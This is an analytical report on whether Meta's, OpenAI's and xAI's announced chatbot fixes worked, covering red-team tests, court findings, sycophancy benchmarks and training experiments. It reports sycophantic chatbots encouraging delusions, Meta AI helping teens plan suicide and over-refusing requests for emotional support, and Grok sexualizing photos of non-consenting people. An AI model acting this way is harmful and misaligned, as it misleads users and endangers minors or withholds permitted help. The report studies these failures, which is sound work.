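A new system prompt or filter could have applied the revised rules to the chatbot's replies sooner. If Meta uses a language model to grade replies and gives that model the text of the rules, the grades would change as soon as the text did, but the chatbot's weights would not change until the next round of training. Meta has not said that it did any of these things when it deleted the passages.

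### The measures after the deletion

On 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters article, Meta announced that it would train its models to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing self-harm with them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, in *DeepLearning.AI*'s newsletter, lists chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp among the products involved. Of Meta's remedies, this one most clearly involves the models' weights. It also suggests that deleting the passages had not changed the models by then, since Meta would have had little reason to train out a tendency that was already gone, though it may have meant the training as an extra precaution.

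Training a model to treat teenagers differently works only if the model's input identifies which users are teenagers. A model trained to decline romantic conversations with users marked as under 18 can still have them with users marked as adults. A 15-year-old who has given a false birthday would then get the adult behavior, even if the training worked perfectly. Meta tries to catch such users with a separate system that predicts their age, so the chatbot's safety depends partly on that system.

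In August, Meta also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. These are chatbots with a persona, unlike the general assistant. The limit makes sense as a stopgap while new training is under way.

In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see the general topics of conversations (*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang, 2025). *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that the controls would start early in 2026 and that parents would not be able to turn off Meta's AI assistant.

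Before those controls were ready, Meta decided to stop offering the characters to teenagers. It announced the pause on 23 January 2026, to take effect worldwide in the "coming weeks" (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). The pause covered anyone who had given a teenage birthday and anyone Meta's technology flagged as a suspected teenager, according to Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul*. These users could still use the assistant.

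Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* reports that Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge the company was developing a new version of the characters for adults and teenagers and did not want to build the parental controls twice. That is a plausible engineering reason for the pause, which Meta did not present as an admission that the August training had failed. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* instead connects the pause with the reports about conversations with minors. Both reasons may have contributed.

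Like Google's pause on images of people, Meta's pause on teenagers' access to its characters removed a function without showing whether anyone had repaired it. If the August training had worked well, teenagers lost access to characters that were already safe. Outside testers could no longer check whether it had worked, because they couldn't use the characters through a teenager's account.

| Date | Measure | What it could change |
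|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Deletion of the passages | The policy document, and later training if Meta applied the new text |
| 29 August 2025 | Training to avoid romance and self-harm topics with teenagers | Weights |
| 29 August 2025 | Fewer AI characters for teenagers | Usage limits |
| October 2025 | Preview of parental controls | Nothing until launch |
| 23 January 2026 | Pause on teenagers' access to AI characters | Usage limits |
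| April 2026 | Parents can see topics from the last seven days | What parents know about chats with the assistant |
| July 2026 | Alerts to parents about self-harm or suicide chats | What parents know about chats with the assistant |
| 5 October 2026 | Parental supervision in the separate Meta AI app | What parents know, and usage limits if they choose a stricter setting |

It is unclear whether teenagers have regained access to the characters. Meta said in January that parental controls would come with the new version, so the launch of those controls would be a good sign that the pause was over. The tools it has launched since then mainly concern the assistant, which the pause never covered. The first, described in Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), shows parents the topics of their teens' recent conversations. Hutchinson (2026) reported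 the alerts about self-harm three months later in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*.

The tools of October 2026 go a little further by letting parents switch a teenager from the default "13+" setting to "Limited Content", which restricts more kinds of conversation (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents still cannot read the conversations. That is a reasonable way to protect a teenager's privacy, but it means a parent could see a harmless topic and miss a reply that broke the rules.

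### The tests of June 2025

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, long before the leak. His case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, and he accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers they posed to children. By the trial in February 2026, the case also covered chatbots, and the court heard about tests Meta had run on them.

The figures became public through Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified as an expert for the state. They come from an internal red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. The chatbot failed 66.8 percent of the time in scenarios involving child sexual exploitation. The failure rate was 63.6 percent for sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8 percent for suicide and self-harm.

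Meta objected that the testers had designed their prompts to provoke violations. Red-teaming is meant to do that, but it makes the failure rates a poor guide to ordinary use. If 1 in 1,000 conversations with teenagers resembled the tests on child sexual exploitation, and the chatbot failed as often as it did in those tests, it would fail this way in about 67 of every 100,000 conversations. The real share could be much higher or lower, and it can't be determined from the tests.

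The results still matter despite this objection, because a safeguard that fails in two out of three attempts will not stop a curious or determined teenager for long. The judge in the case, Bryan Biedscheid, later wrote that it was "reasonably expected" that adolescents and others would misuse chatbots. He was not ruling on the June tests, but his remark makes it harder to dismiss a failure on the grounds that somebody provoked it.

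Meta also objected that it had never launched the tested product. If so, the tests may have served their purpose, much as OpenAI's did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. McCoy instead treated the results as evidence about the chatbots Meta offers. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, his evidence showed that Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67 percent of the time.

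Who is right depends on how similar the unlaunched product was to the chatbots already in use. If they ran on the same weights and differed only in their personas or system prompts, the launched chatbots might well fail in the same ways. If the product had its own post-training, or lacked filters that Meta would have added before launch, its failures would be much weaker evidence about the chatbots teenagers were using. Meta could settle this by naming the model and safeguards in the test, and by publishing results for a product it did launch.

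On either reading, the figures don't test Meta's remedies, because the report predates the deletion by about two months and the promise of new training by nearly three. It could at most serve as a baseline. To measure the effect, Meta would need to run the same prompts on a later version with the same safeguards. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, so that testing is left to outside groups such as the nonprofit Common Sense Media.

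A second round of tests would also need to define failure the same way as the first. If the June graders used the standards in force at the time, they may have passed romantic replies to children that would fail under the revised standards. The failure rate could then rise after Meta deleted the passages, even if the model had not changed. For a fair comparison, graders would need to apply the revised standards to both sets of replies.

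### The verdict and the order on chatbots

The jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026 and awarded $375 million, the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), the jury counted 37,500 users twice, once for misrepresenting the safety of the platforms and once for "unconscionable practices". The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenage users. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal.

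The verdict concerns what Meta told people about its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. Chatbots were a small part of the evidence, and the size of the penalty does not show what the jury thought of McCoy's figures or whether Meta's models had improved since the summer of 2025.

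A second phase of the trial, held without a jury, dealt with the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. Biedscheid ruled for the state on 6 August 2026 and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people's mental health problems. He gave his reasons in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He cited testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can draw chatbots into sexualized conversations. Biedscheid did not mention the June figures.

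Meta's defense plainly irritated the judge. The company had spent much of the trial explaining how often adolescents get around its age checks and other safety tools. But when the subject turned to chatbots, he wrote, Meta "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended.

He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The order comes close to the policy Stone described to Reuters a year earlier, but a court can enforce it. Deleting passages from a rulebook might help Meta prohibit these conversations, but the order also requires Meta to make sure they do not happen.

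Biedscheid left the method to Meta, which could retrain its models, filter their replies or keep teenagers away from some chatbots. Any of these could protect a child, so compliance would not show that Meta had changed the models' weights.

The order may also leave out chatbots on WhatsApp, which both the standards and the promise of new training covered. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court stated that its orders to end the nuisance apply to Facebook and Instagram but not to WhatsApp, because WhatsApp does not recommend strangers or harmful content to adolescents. That is a sensible reason to exclude a messaging service, but it is unrelated to chatbots inside one. The order's paragraph on chatbots names no platform, so Meta and the state could disagree about whether it covers those on WhatsApp.

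The state will be largely responsible for checking compliance. Biedscheid refused its request for an independent child safety monitor, partly because the state had been vague about what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must file a progress report in the court record every six months, and the state can return to court if it believes the company has fallen short. The order does not require the reports to include chatbot test results, though the state could run its own tests.

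These obligations last five years. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeals end, which could also delay the reports.

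## Outside tests of chatbots after the announced fix

Under the New Mexico judgment, the state can test for itself whether Meta's chatbots still flirt with minors. Anyone with an account can run similar tests on most chatbots, and journalists, academics and a rival AI company have done so. Their results don't depend on what the company says about its fix. But many of the tests are small, and the testers could rarely see what the company had changed, so the tests are better at finding a remaining fault than at proving that a company has removed one.

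### How many clean answers it takes

After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, CNN reporter Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT offered to explore the idea metaphorically but said there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That answer was sensible, but a chatbot that played along with such questions 30 percent of the time would still pass a one-question test 70 percent of the time.

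A later article, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, describes five small tests of a more recent version of ChatGPT. In the best one, the reporter said that social media had made people happier, then opened a new conversation and said that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. Neither reply looks sycophantic alone, but together they suggest that ChatGPT adjusted its answers towards the user's view. The second claim may also have better evidence behind it, which would explain the stronger agreement.

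A chatbot that fails on 2 percent of prompts will still answer 20 in a row without failing about 67 percent of the time (0.98^20), so 20 good answers are weak proof of a fix. To rule out a 2 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 150 good answers in a row, because a chatbot failing at that rate would produce a run that long less than 5 percent of the time.

| True failure rate | Chance that 20 prompts all come back clean | Clean prompts needed to rule the rate out with 95% confidence |
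|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, five clean answers rule out only failure rates above about 45 percent.

The arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the use the tester cares about. Asking one question 150 times shows only how often the chatbot fails on that question. Replies within one long conversation are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it.

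Showing that a company has reduced a fault can take thousands of prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 percent of answers to 1 percent, a tester needs about 2,300 prompts before the fix and another 2,300 after it. Few outsiders collect thousands of answers before a scandal, because they don't know it is coming.

Failed tests are easier to interpret than passed ones. If a company claims its chatbot can no longer give a certain answer, one instance of that answer disproves the claim. If a fault is common, a few dozen prompts will usually show that it is.

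### ChatGPT in the months after the rollback

Nine days after the rollback, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, criticized the company in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (Adler, 2025) for having no tests for sycophancy. He also asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Georgetown Law points to two free public datasets for measuring sycophancy, so OpenAI could have run tests at little expense, and outsiders could use the datasets too.

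Whether a fix appears to have worked depends on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. *Syco-bench*, an independent benchmark, measures how often a model sides with the user against a friend, how far it shifts towards the user's opinion, whether it prefers an idea because the user proposed it, and whether it plays along with delusions. Models that do well on one of these four parts do not reliably do well on the others. CNN's question about being a god tests whether a chatbot plays along with delusions, while TechRadar's pair of opinions tests whether it shifts towards the user's view, so a good result on either is weak evidence about the other. *Syco-bench* suggests that the four may be largely separate faults, or that some of the tests may not measure sycophancy very well.

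Anthropic ran a much larger test in June and early July 2025, about two months after the rollback and before GPT-5 came out. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to test each other's models. A version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 longer ones (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Another copy of Claude graded the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was grading.

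Every model in the exercise except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy, including GPT-4o, so OpenAI's rollback of that model had not eliminated the fault. The worst behavior, encouraging users who appeared to be delusional, was especially common in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic criticized its own model as openly as OpenAI's, although it had an obvious interest in finding fault with a competitor.

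Models that encouraged the delusion usually began by questioning it and suggesting that the user seek help, then gradually became supportive as the user ignored this over a few turns. A one-question test like CNN's would record only the initial, more cautious response.

The exercise can't show how often ChatGPT fails. Bowman and colleagues warn that their absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios. They also tested models through the developer interface with some filters relaxed, and expect that many of their findings won't apply to the ChatGPT product.

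### GPT-4o against its successors

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and users complained that the new model was cold, Surge AI arranged a blind comparison. It recruited 490 paid evaluators, who held 850 conversations on subjects such as personal advice and venting. Each evaluator wrote a prompt, saw a reply from each model without knowing which was which, and rated both on 13 points.

The evaluators found some sycophancy in 9 percent of GPT-4o's replies (about 77) and 2 percent of GPT-5's (about 17), a difference much too large to be due to chance. This 78 percent drop is close to the reductions OpenAI itself measured.

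Surge AI sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, so it benefits when people conclude that automated tests miss something. It paid for this study itself and did not involve any AI lab. The blind design is also a strength, but the evaluators were judging flattery aimed at themselves. People who enjoy a compliment may not mark it as a fault, which would make both percentages too low.

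The evaluators also preferred GPT-4o overall, by 48 percent to 43, with the rest undecided. Surge AI calls this a "clear preference", which is too strong. With 850 conversations, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that people liked the two models about equally, even though one flattered them far more often. If so, an A/B test that asks users which version they prefer is a poor way to detect sycophancy, as OpenAI discovered in April.

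Surge AI used the developer interface, as most researchers do because it is easy to automate and cheap. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested both the developer interface and the ChatGPT website. They wrote 14 opening prompts involving conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis or pseudoscience, and had Kimi K2, a language model from China, play a user who believed in them. For the website tests, research assistants pasted each message into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns. The team ran every prompt on both models through both the interface and the website, producing 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

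Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion. They also rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behavior as GPT-4o, but only slightly more good behavior. It remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

The two assistants' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The person pasting messages into ChatGPT knew which model was answering. The main results held whichever grader the team used, but when GPT-5 was the grader, it was grading its own replies. Each model had only 14 conversations in each setting, and the 20 replies within each conversation were not independent. The study is large enough to show a threefold difference but probably not a small one.

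Results depended about as much on where a model was tested as on which model it was. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the developer interface as on the website, and it referred users to outside help 40 times less often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website. Comparing the models only through the developer interface would therefore have exaggerated how much safer ChatGPT became for website users.

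Later studies also found improvement. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI did not write these tests, so the improvement it reported is unlikely to be only an artifact of its own narrow grader. But like OpenAI's own figures, these comparisons with newer models were all made after the rollback, so they can't show how much the rollback helped.

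A fall in sycophancy also doesn't show how much less candid a chatbot still is than people. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, with people. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that they used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. One writer had left trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. The average doesn't separate GPT-5 from GPT-4o, but it shows that flattery was common across the industry, and the trash example shows that it could sound reasonable.

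### Meta AI on the day before the new training

Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published its assessment of Meta AI on 28 August 2025. The next day, Meta announced that it would train its models to avoid the subjects of romance and self-harm with teenagers. The assessment therefore can't show whether the training worked, but it is a useful baseline. Unlike Meta's own red-teaming that June, it covered products already in use.

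The testers found that Meta AI would help teenagers plan joint suicide, drug use and bullying campaigns against other students. It missed clear signs that a user was in crisis. Some of its companion characters claimed to be real people and to have seen the teenager "in the hallway". The chatbot also stored details such as an extreme weight-loss goal and brought them up in later conversations.

Meta AI was also too cautious at times. It refused legitimate questions about friendship and growing up, and often answered requests for emotional support with "Sorry, I can't help". A retest should count both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. If Meta blocked every conversation that mentioned self-harm, the chatbot would stop helping to plan it, but would also refuse more teenagers looking for support.

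The nonprofit's summary lists kinds of failure but not how often each occurred, so it is a weak basis for measuring improvement. If Meta later cut the failure rate from, say, 60 percent to 6, a patient tester could still find an example of each kind, and the findings would look much the same. Common Sense Media was also not a neutral observer, since it launched a petition against Meta's companions along with the assessment and wanted the system "completely rebuilt". That doesn't make the examples false, but other testers would need the scripts and the counts to repeat the work.

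### Grok and photographs of real people

xAI's image scandal of January 2026 is separate from the failures of the previous year, but reporters tested the remedy within days of its announcement. For weeks, users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Decoder cites an estimate by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh that Grok was generating about 6,700 undressing or sexually suggestive images an hour.

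xAI's first response was a usage limit. On 9 January, as Fortune (2026) reported, it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, who would be easier to identify if they misused it. They could still make the images. Five days later the company announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says that this change applied to paying subscribers too.

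In its stated rules, X claims "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content". A picture of a clothed stranger edited to show them in a bikini is not nudity, but it is hard to read "unwanted sexual content" as excluding it.

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain tested Grok between 14 and 16 January and again on 27 and 28 January. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person.

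In the second round Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67 percent, down from 82 percent in the first. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the fall was random. It could realistically be chance, since a gap this wide would appear at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The rounds also used different numbers of prompts, so the two sets can't have been identical. Still, the second round was large enough to show that the problem remained. Allowing for chance, Grok's compliance rate on prompts like those in that round was probably between 52 and 80 percent.

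xAI did not say what it had changed between the two rounds. It repeatedly sent Reuters the same reply: "Legacy Media Lies".

xAI could have defended itself better by pointing out that its announcement referred to "the Grok account". Reuters found that this public account on X was no longer producing images at the same rate, and the failures came from the Grok chatbot. xAI may therefore have done what it literally announced while leaving another way to make the same pictures. Users who saw the headlines probably would not have guessed this, and the distinction is unlikely to matter to the people pictured.

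The public account is also harder to judge than the chatbot, because Reuters gave no count for it. If 1 in 100 of the earlier images were still allowed, users would be making 67 of them an hour. To rule out a failure rate that high, a tester would need to try about 300 prompts without getting such an image.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the identical or near-identical prompts that Reuters gave them, so it is difficult to argue that preventing such images was technically infeasible. The refusals are also evidence that Gemini has firm limits on editing photographs of real people, but they are not evidence about its 2024 fault, which concerned whether it drew the right people when nobody had uploaded a photograph.

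### New weights or a new filter

If one company's model produces a forbidden image for 40 percent of a tester's prompts and a filter catches 95 percent of those images, the tester receives a forbidden image for 2 percent of the prompts. If a second company uses no filter but retrains its model until it produces a forbidden image for only 2 percent of the prompts, the two products get the same score, although the first company's model has not improved.

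The difference may appear only when users find wording that the filter misses. The first product's failure rate could then jump to 40 percent, while the second's might stay near 2 percent. But an outsider who sees such a jump can't be sure of the cause, because retraining can also leave gaps that unusual wording exposes.

The form of a refusal is an unreliable clue to whether it came from a filter or from the model itself. Grok failed to produce a sexualized image for 24 of the 98 prompts Reuters gave it, and it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. Other attempts produced no response, a generic error message or pictures of different, apparently invented people. An error message suggests a filter and a reasoned objection suggests the model's own reply, but a company can attach a polite explanation to a filter or train a model to give a curt stock refusal. Some of the errors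 may also have been ordinary technical faults.

Comparing a chatbot's website with the developer interface gives a little evidence about whether a change in behavior came from the model's weights. OpenAI provides particular models through the developer interface so that researchers can study how ChatGPT behaves, and Kirgis and colleagues assumed that these had the same underlying weights as the models on the website. If so, something outside the weights, such as the system prompt or a filter, nearly halved GPT-4o's bad behavior on the website. If the weights differed, the comparison can't show whether the weights or something outside them caused the drop.

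The models available there also changed. When the team retested the same model two months later, under the same name, its behavior had completely reversed. The team could not tell from the results alone whether OpenAI had retrained the model or given it new instructions.

Anthropic came closer to testing GPT-4o's trained behaviour because OpenAI had relaxed some of the filters for the exercise. Few outsiders get such help, and Anthropic expects tests coordinated this closely to be a small part of its safety work. The same testers would need this access both before and after a fix to find out whether it had changed the model's weights.

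## Controlled experiments: what instructions, shorter conversations and retraining can change

In a controlled experiment, researchers can give one model the same questions and vary only its instructions, the length of the conversation or its training. Outside testers of a chatbot can seldom do this. Many of these experiments use small open models, because anyone can download and alter their weights, so the results are only a rough guide to ChatGPT or Grok. But they show what each kind of remedy can achieve.

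### How instructions fade

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard early experiment. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers checked whether a copy still obeyed its prompt by swapping in a test question and using a short program to score the answer, in this case for how closely it matched French.

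Both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within the eight rounds. Llama 2 also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. Microsoft had described something similar in February 2023, saying that Bing Chat tended to take on the user's tone.

Li and colleagues suspect that models stop following their instructions because of how they distribute attention. When a model chooses its next word, it gives a weight to every earlier piece of text, and the weights add up to 1. In a smaller version of Llama 2, the system prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Boosting attention to the system prompt helped the model keep following its instructions, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

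*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes later work that found the same decline in several model architectures. One study it cites found that models gradually stopped following the constraints users had set and eventually returned to their default way of responding. This is a problem for a company that uses an instruction to suppress a trained tendency, because that tendency is the default the model returns to.

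A model can also drift when it has been given no instructions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models without a system prompt. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that separates ordinary assistant replies from replies in which the model plays some other character, and they tracked it through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing tasks, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

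Long conversations also make models worse at ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the descriptions of tasks such as math problems and database queries into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed 39 percent worse on average than when they got the whole description at once. When they got all the pieces as a list in one message, they performed at about 95 percent of the level they reached with the original description, so splitting the description itself did little harm.

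The models lost little ability, with their best attempts only 16 percent worse, but they became less reliable, and the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details early and then rely on the guess. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than any unreliability in the models. Under either explanation, task scores are only indirect evidence of whether chatbots follow a company's principles, since a chatbot that loses track of a math problem won't necessarily insult users.

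### What this implies for a turn limit

These results support the basic idea behind Microsoft's five-turn cap. A new session removes the text that competes with the system prompt, along with any bad replies the model might imitate. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of false medical claims, found that when users offered no evidence, models gave in to them in 2.0 percent of single-turn trials and 8.7 percent of multi-turn trials. When users cited several fake sources, the gap was narrower, at 3.1 percent versus 5.7 percent.

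Starting again can also work better than correcting a conversation that has gone wrong. In Laban and colleagues' tests on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 when it received the task details one at a time. Repeating all the details in a final message raised the score to 76.6, still far below the 93.0 it reached when it had the full description from the start. For a user whom Bing Chat cut off after five turns, starting a new session with a complete question was probably better than continuing the old one.

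The number of turns is a crude measure of risk, though. Laban and colleagues saw performance fall in conversations of only two turns, and no usable chatbot could have a cap that low. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message was a good predictor of how far the next reply would be from the model's usual character, explaining 53 to 77 percent of the variation, but a poor predictor of how much the model had moved since its previous reply. A model can therefore drift out of character on the second turn if the user says something emotionally raw enough, and stay steady through 30 turns of debugging.

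A cap still helps if users need time to work up to such messages. The researchers acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it, and few people start a conversation by demanding that a search assistant describe its inner life.

Reminding the model of its role may achieve much of what a cap on conversation length does, without ending the conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in very long coding sessions, where software periodically condenses the earlier text to save space. Condensing the text did not reliably restore a model's intended manner, but a single reminder largely did. Coding sessions differ greatly from arguments about whether a chatbot has feelings, so a company would have to test reminders on its own product.

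Memory features weaken a cap on conversation length because they carry details from old conversations into new ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often become more sycophantic when they have context from earlier exchanges with a user. Research is thinnest on conversations as long as Microsoft eventually allowed, which was 30 turns by June 2023 for Bing Chat. *SPINE* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of up to 25 turns, describes longer pressure that adapts to the model's replies as underexplored.

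### One added sentence

OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy with a new instruction in April 2025 and new training in August 2025, but on different models. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on the same task, using 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer is in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts, and a sycophantic model should fail to do so in many of those.

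The researchers tried several prompts as well as fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Adding one sentence asking for "direct advice, even if critical" worked best for most of the eight models. None of the methods improved Claude or Gemini. Across all eight models, with Claude and Gemini left unchanged, the average share of blameworthy writers excused fell from 44 to 27 percent.

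But the sentence also made the models harsher on the innocent writers in the other half of the posts. The share of innocent writers whom the models blamed rose from 25 to 42 percent, and overall accuracy went from 66 to 65 percent. One of the Llama 4 models went from wrongly blaming 38 percent of innocent writers to 77 percent. GPT-4o did better, with accuracy rising from 72 to 75 percent.

The researchers wrote instructions against each kind of sycophancy and gave them to GPT-4o for open-ended requests for advice. Its scores improved on every measure, but they overstated its progress. When it challenged a user's assumptions, it often did so superficially, without the useful objections that people had raised.

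*FIGS* (2026) found a related problem in cold replies from GPT-5.6 Luna that were designed to score as low as possible on three measures of this kind. The replies passed on those measures, but most failed a separate test of whether a reply reassures users as much as the situation warrants.

Instructions have not always helped in more recent tests either. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction reduced changes from a correct to an incorrect answer by at most 6.5 percentage points. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao changed from a correct answer to expressing uncertainty in more than 20 percent of cases. In *THESIS-MoE* (2026), the user's opinion influenced three open models 8 to 29 percent more when researchers told them to answer objectively.

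The effect of an instruction evidently depends heavily on the model, so a company can't assume that a prompt works just because it sounds sensible or worked on the previous version. Without a measurement from OpenAI, we can't tell whether its April 2025 prompt edit did a lot of good, very little good or some harm.

### Training a model to stand firm

The idea of training a model out of sycophancy is a few years old. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with an early version. They fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion of it. Sycophancy fell significantly, including on prompts the models had not seen in training.

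Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, looked for side effects of suppressing sycophancy. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then trained four small open models on pairs of answers in which the better one kept the original position, and tested them on new questions from the same four collections.

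This training made the models give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the models also became worse at accepting evidence. The remaining 4 of the 16 all involved Qwen3, which seldom gave in before the training and did so more often afterwards.

The researchers also trained each model on both kinds of example together, so that it would learn when to stand firm and when to change its mind. The results for Llama 3.1, in percentage points, show how much the choice of examples matters:

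| Questions | Giving in, after training to stand firm | Accepting evidence, after training to stand firm | Giving in, after training on both | Accepting evidence, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Claims to check (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
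| Math problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

When the task was to check claims, training the model only to stand firm made it much more stubborn, while the mixed training kept most of the benefit without that damage. But the mixed training also made Llama 3.1 give in more often on math problems, and it failed to improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations tested across the four models.

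Training can also teach a model something broader than its designers intended. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model on math problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. OpenAI's ratings signal may have gone wrong in a similar way, since a thumbs-up for agreeing with a correct user is harmless in itself but could still teach the model to agree when the user is wrong.

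*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a better-designed comparison that includes both correct and mistaken users. It rewards one model for agreeing with users when they are right and contradicting them when they are wrong. As a control, it trains a second model on the same prompts, but with the better and worse answers shuffled at random. Any difference between the two models should then come from learning which answers are better. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o had no such control.

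Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that prompts, like retraining, can make models stubborn. They tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim from either the user or a source such as an expert or a textbook. Some of the claims were right and would have corrected a mistake by the model.

System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user made the models less likely to accept suggestions from the reliable source as well as from the user, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match). Even without a warning, Claude Opus 5 accepted both kinds of suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, against 78 percent for Sonnet, and the reliable source's suggestion 27 percent of the time, against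 98 percent for Sonnet. Measuring only deference to the user would therefore make Opus look far better.

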